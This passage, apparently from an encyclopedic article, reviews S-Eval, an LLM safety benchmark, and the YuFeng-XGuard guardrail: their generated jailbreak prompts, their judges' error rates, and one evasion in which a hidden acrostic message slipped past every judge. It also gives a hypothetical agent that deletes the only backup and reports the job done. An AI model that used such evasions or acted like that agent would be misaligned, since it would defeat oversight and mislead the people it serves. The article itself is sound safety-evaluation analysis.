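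FairRec and the LLM safety test S-Eval also share two of Li's co-authors, Dongxia Wang and Jingyi Wang. Both papers appeared through ISSTA, a software testing conference, according to dblp. S-Eval's preprint came out in May 2024, two months before the fairBERTs preprint, so Li began publishing on LLMs while he was still working on fairness.

His employer's needs could explain the sequence equally well. Alibaba has to filter spam on Taobao and, because it sells goods online, has good reason to check its recommendations. Li may have chosen these subjects because they suited his methods, or the company may have assigned them to him.

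## Testing and guarding large language models, 2024 to 2026

Because an LLM can write anything, testers can't check its answers against a list, as they can with a text classifier that gives one of a few labels. A safety test for an LLM needs many risky prompts and a way to decide whether each answer is harmful. Xiaohan Yuan of Zhejiang University and colleagues built S-Eval to write the prompts and judge the answers automatically. Li was the second author.

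### How S-Eval builds a test

S-Eval starts from a taxonomy of the harms that a safety test should cover. Yuan and colleagues drew it up from government policies, companies' content rules, and research in sociology and criminology. The top level has eight dimensions: crimes and illegal activities, hate speech, physical and mental health, ethics and morality, data privacy, cybersecurity, extremism, and inappropriate suggestions, meaning careless advice on finance, medicine or law. Below these are 25 categories and two finer levels, which end in 102 specific risks. Tax evasion, for example, falls under economic crimes, which fall under crimes and illegal activities.

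The 102 risks are defined at uneven levels of detail. Data privacy accounts for 36 of them, with separate entries for phone numbers and email addresses, while defamation is a single risk. The prompts are spread more evenly, and only about 13% of the base prompts concern privacy.

Ordinary LLMs are poor at writing such prompts. When Yuan and colleagues asked for prompts about crime, GPT-4 refused 80% of the requests and produced a usable prompt for only 12.3%. The group therefore fine-tuned Qwen-14B-Chat, an Alibaba model, on examples that removed its safety training and taught it to write tests. The fine-tuned model produced a usable prompt for 82.8% of requests. It can work from the definition of a risk, from background material collected online, or from an older prompt that needs to be less obvious. It first writes base prompts, which ask for something risky directly, and then turns each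 one into ten attack prompts, each using a different known type of jailbreak.

S-Eval filters out near-duplicate prompts. It also has several LLMs answer each base prompt and keeps the prompt only if their answers have an average safety confidence below 0.95. The scores are therefore useful for comparing models on difficult prompts but do not estimate how often ordinary users receive harmful answers.

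The full set has 10,000 base prompts and 100,000 attack prompts in each of Chinese and English, or 220,000 in total. Yuan and colleagues also offer three smaller versions for testers with less money. They say the public release mixes only a few high-risk prompts with lower-risk ones as a precaution.

Developers can cover a new risk by giving the test-writing model a definition of it or adding to the model's background material. When newer models learn to refuse old prompts, the test-writing model can rewrite those prompts, and the developers can tighten the filter or use safer models in it.

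### The safety judge and its errors

A model's safety score is the share of base prompts it answers safely, and a safety judge decides which answers are safe. To build the judge, Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned another copy of Qwen-14B-Chat on 100,000 questions and answers. GPT-4 labelled these first, and specialists corrected its mistakes. The judge gives a label, a score and an explanation. The group compared it with other methods on 2,000 answers that people had labelled:

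| Judge | Accuracy, Chinese | Accuracy, English | Unsafe answers caught, Chinese | Unsafe answers caught, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-Eval's judge | 92.23% | 88.23% | 88.98% | 84.13% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 78.00% | 72.36% | 58.27% | 47.60% |
| LLaMA-Guard-2 | 76.23% | 69.32% | 54.07% | 41.13% |
| Searching for refusal phrases | 74.12% | 70.19% | 61.15% | 62.84% |

Accuracy here means balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsafe answers caught and the share of safe answers passed. In English, S-Eval's judge has a balanced accuracy of 88.2% and catches 84.1% of unsafe answers, so it must pass about 92.3% of safe answers.

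If a model's true safety rate is *s*, and the judge passes a share *b* of safe answers and catches a share *r* of unsafe ones, the measured rate is

*m* = *s* × *b* + (1 − *s*) × (1 − *r*).

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers in English, of which 800 are safe. S-Eval's judge would pass about 739 of the safe answers and 32 of the 200 unsafe ones, for a measured safety rate of 77%, compared with the true 80%. GPT-4-Turbo, the weaker judge, would pass about 777 safe answers and 105 unsafe ones, for a measured rate of 88%, which makes the model look safer than it is.

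The size and direction of the error depend on how safe the model is. With S-Eval's judge, a model that was safe half the time would score 54%, while a perfectly safe one would score only 92%. A true gap of ten points between two models would shrink to fewer than eight. The ranking would stay the same if the judge made errors at the same rates on every model, but the test can't show whether it does, because all 2,000 answers came from Qwen-7B-Chat, which belongs to the same family as the judge. Across 12 models, the scores from S-Eval's judge and LLaMA-Guard-2 had a correlation of 0.92, which is good evidence for the ranking but little evidence that the scores themselves are right.

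Yuan and colleagues name imperfect judging and the amount of test data as the main threats to their results.

### What S-Eval found

The group tested 21 LLMs on 1,000 base prompts and 10,000 attack prompts per language, though it tested some models in only one language. Baidu's ErnieBot-4.0 had the highest safety scores, 79.7% in Chinese and 87.6% in English, perhaps because of a separate filter around the model. The lowest scores were 46.7% for Yi-34B-Chat in Chinese and 34.2% for Mistral-7B in English. An older set of prompts, AdvBench, separated the models less well, because 11 of the 17 models tested in English scored above 95% on it.

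To test other languages, Yuan and colleagues translated the prompts with Google Translate, then translated the answers into English for the judge. Baichuan2-13B's score fell from 77.4% in English to 33.9% in Korean. GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo together averaged 56.0% in English and 46.2% in Swahili. The group concludes that models are less safe in languages with less training text. However, the same two models averaged 51.5% in French, below their averages in Korean and Bengali, so the amount of training text cannot fully explain the differences.

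ChatGLM3-6B had the highest safety score in Korean, where it often gave irrelevant or repetitive answers. A model can therefore score high on safety because it is unable to answer.

LLMs choose their words partly at random, and developers can adjust how much. Yuan and colleagues found that more randomness made the Qwen and LLaMA-2 models less safe, but they used only prompts that each model had answered safely with randomness turned off. The safety scores therefore started at 100% and could only fall, so the test could not show whether randomness also turns some unsafe answers into safe ones.

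Safety also rose with model size in three families, then fell for the largest model in each. LLaMA-2's safety fell from 85.1% at 13 billion parameters to 77.2% at 70 billion. Qwen's smaller drop, from 73.5% to 71.5%, could be due to chance in a test of 1,000 prompts.

On average, 48.5% of the Chinese attack prompts and 43.6% of the English ones led to answers that the judge labelled unsafe. When the group counted a model as failing a base prompt if any of the ten attacks worked, the rates rose to 98.6% and 95.6%. The judge's errors could inflate these higher rates considerably. If a model answered all ten English attacks safely, and the judge independently mislabelled 7.7% of safe answers, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.923<sup>10</sup>, or about 55%. Errors on similar answers probably cluster, which would make the actual chance lower.

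### The journal version, Octopus and the deployment claim

A longer version of the S-Eval paper, in *ACM Transactions on Software Engineering and Methodology*, increases the number of models to 29 and examines how reasoning affects safety. It also adds a "constitutional defence", which applies different safety constraints to a model, apparently without changing the model.

IS2Lab, a Zhejiang University lab, updated its public *S-Eval Leaderboard* (2024) on 9 October 2025. It includes an August 2025 entry for an open-weight reasoning model with a safety score of 91.2%, higher than any score in the original paper. The judge's errors matter more at that level, because the original judge would have given even a perfectly safe model only about 92% in English.

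The update came with a new public judge, Octopus, a newer Qwen model fine-tuned on S-Eval data alone. Alibaba-AAIG's *Octopus* compares judges by F1, a score that combines the share of unsafe answers caught with the share of flagged answers that are unsafe. Octopus has the highest average over four test sets, 84.7, against 80.9 for the next best, MD-Judge. This lead comes entirely from S-Eval's own test set; on the other three, Octopus averages 82.8, behind MD-Judge at 84.8 and WildGuard at 83.4, although MD-Judge's training data included some data from one of them. Alibaba-AAIG warns that Octopus may do less well on future outside tests than on S-Eval.

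The Octopus page credits Alibaba Security and IS2Lab but no individual authors, and its requested citation is the S-Eval paper. The citation connects Li to the research behind Octopus but does not show that he worked on the judge itself.

Yuan and colleagues write that their industrial partner, named in the journal version as Alibaba, uses S-Eval to test several LLMs "serving millions of users". They present this as evidence that S-Eval is effective in practice. If the claim is accurate, S-Eval works well enough for a large company to run it on real products, but this doesn't show that the products became safer. To show that, Alibaba would need to publish how many failures the tests found, how many it fixed, and whether harmful answers became less common afterwards.

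### YuFeng-XGuard

S-Eval tests a model before release, while YuFeng-XGuard is a guardrail for models already in use. Li is the corresponding author of the YuFeng-XGuard paper and one of its nine "core contributors". In April 2026, it was the only 2026 paper by Li on Hui Xue's dblp page, which would not list work Li did without Xue.

The guardrail uses S-Eval's taxonomy with an extra dimension for risks involving minors, for a total of nine dimensions and 28 categories. *YuFeng-XGuard* attributes all nine to S-Eval, but the S-Eval paper lists eight dimensions.

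Given a prompt, an answer or both, the model first writes a short code for one of the 28 categories or for "safe". The probability it assigns to that code is its confidence. If the predicted category is *c*, the system blocks the text when

*s<sub>c</sub>* ≥ *τ<sub>c</sub>*,

where *s<sub>c</sub>* is the confidence and *τ<sub>c</sub>* is a limit that the operator sets for that category. The model can stop there, which makes it fast, or go on to write an explanation for a human reviewer.

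Operators can also change the policy without retraining the model, by adding a category to the instructions or widening or narrowing an existing one. In one example, an online shop adds a category that bans wildlife traps and other restricted goods. A user asks for help advertising a mousetrap that also catches weasels, and the model assigns the request to the new category with a confidence of 0.67. The limit of 0.5 that the developers used for prompts in their experiments would block this request, but a limit of 0.8 would allow it.

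The developers trained the model to follow such changes by having another LLM write rules that either preserved or reversed a text's original label. A model trained on these examples cannot rely only on what usually counts as harmful. On a test of new shopping rules, YuFeng-XGuard had an F1 of 0.91, compared with 0.77 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-SafeGuard. It did worse when the boundaries of existing categories changed, with an F1 of 0.75, and 35% of the texts it flagged were false alarms. Only the larger version, with 8 billion parameters, supports these policy changes.

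The model writes the category before the explanation, so the explanation cannot have influenced that decision. The explanations therefore reveal less about the model's reasoning than the paper suggests when it describes them as exposing the "internal reasoning process". The developers also tried having the model explain first, which usually made it slightly less accurate until they added reinforcement learning that rewarded correct labels. They left reinforcement learning out of the final model because explaining first is slower and reinforcement learning improved immediate decisions only slightly.

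The developers compared YuFeng-XGuard with other open guardrails, again by F1:

| Test | YuFeng-XGuard, 8B | Best other guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| General prompts | 82.8 | 79.4 (PolyGuard) |
| General answers | 85.7 | 83.6 (Qwen3Guard) |
| Prompts in many languages | 83.9 | 85.7 (Qwen3Guard) |
| Answers in many languages | 83.8 | 82.6 (Qwen3Guard) |
| Jailbreak prompts | 97.6 | 94.2 (PolyGuard) |
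| Answers to jailbreaks | 82.3 | 81.5 (GPT-OSS-SafeGuard) |

S-Eval again contributes to YuFeng-XGuard's lead, because the developers used S-Eval data to train the model as well as to test it. Without S-Eval, YuFeng-XGuard averages 84.9 on general answers, behind one setting of Qwen3Guard at 85.9. It still leads on general prompts without S-Eval, mainly because it scored 41.9 on a test of needless refusals, where PolyGuard scored 10.3.

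The developers acknowledge that new kinds of attack may defeat the guardrail and that it may have inherited biases from the LLMs that labelled its training data. They add that its default policy may not suit every country's laws and culture, and that it may misread vague or contradictory rules.

### An outside test of the guardrail

In September 2026, Yang, Huang and colleagues, mainly from the Chinese AI company iFLYTEK and its affiliate SparkShield, published *Who Judges the Judges?*, an independent test of seven safety judges. They collected Chinese answers from four LLMs and compared the judges' verdicts with reference labels. Most of the questions were adversarial versions of simpler ones. On the adversarial questions, YuFeng-XGuard caught 63.5% of the unsafe answers, the most of any judge, and had the highest F1, 59.7. It also wrongly flagged 12.4% of the safe answers. WildGuard wrongly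 flagged 3.1% of the safe answers but caught only 23.1% of the unsafe ones.

YuFeng-XGuard did well against its competitors but missed more than a third of the unsafe answers. If its error rates were the same for every model, the safety gap it measured between two models would be about half the true gap. All seven judges did worst on answers that hid a message in the first characters of successive lines. The best judge caught only 26.4% of the unsafe answers in one version of this test and 13.8% in the other. TextShield, which Li had worked on earlier, also dealt with Chinese text that filters fail to detect.

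Some of the disagreements may reflect different rules, because Yang and colleagues ran each judge with its recommended template but scored it against their company's internal policy. In one example, a user asked for a translation of a French sentence that praised smoking and dismissed its dangers. YuFeng-XGuard labelled the faithful translation safe, but the reference label was unsafe because the answer repeated the message without a warning. Many people would agree with YuFeng-XGuard's label. The reference labels came from other LLMs, with experts checking a sample, so they may also contain errors. The dataset page for the test, *C-SafeQA*, warns against using it to establish that a model is safe to deploy.

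Judges can also overestimate harm. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) argues that current tests count realistic-looking but incorrect instructions as successful jailbreaks. It proposes breaking an answer into steps and checking whether each is correct. S-Eval's judge does not include such a check.

### Harmful content and harmful conduct

A broader objection is that these tests measure what a model writes, while LLMs increasingly work as agents that run programs, send messages and change files. S-Eval's judge receives one prompt and one answer. Suppose a user asks an agent to free up space on a server, and it deletes the only backup and reports that the job is done. The request and the report are both harmless as text. The harm comes from the deletion, which the judge has no record of, and assessing it requires facts about the server, such as whether another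 backup exists.

The taxonomy has the same limitation. Its cybersecurity dimension covers hacking and unauthorized access, but the test prompts check only whether the model will help a person do these things. A model could refuse every such request and still exceed its own permissions while carrying out an ordinary task. Yuan and colleagues adapted a prompt from R-Judge, which tests whether LLMs recognize risks in agents' behaviour, but used it only to judge single answers.

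Content tests still matter for agents because an agent that readily writes malicious code is more dangerous than a chatbot that does. Agents also issue many commands as text, which a guardrail could screen. For example, an operator could try writing a rule for YuFeng-XGuard against deleting backups. But its developers tested changeable policies on shopping rules and the boundaries of content categories, so it is unknown how well it would screen an agent's actions. Yang and colleagues likewise state that their results do not establish how reliably judges assess records of agents' actions.
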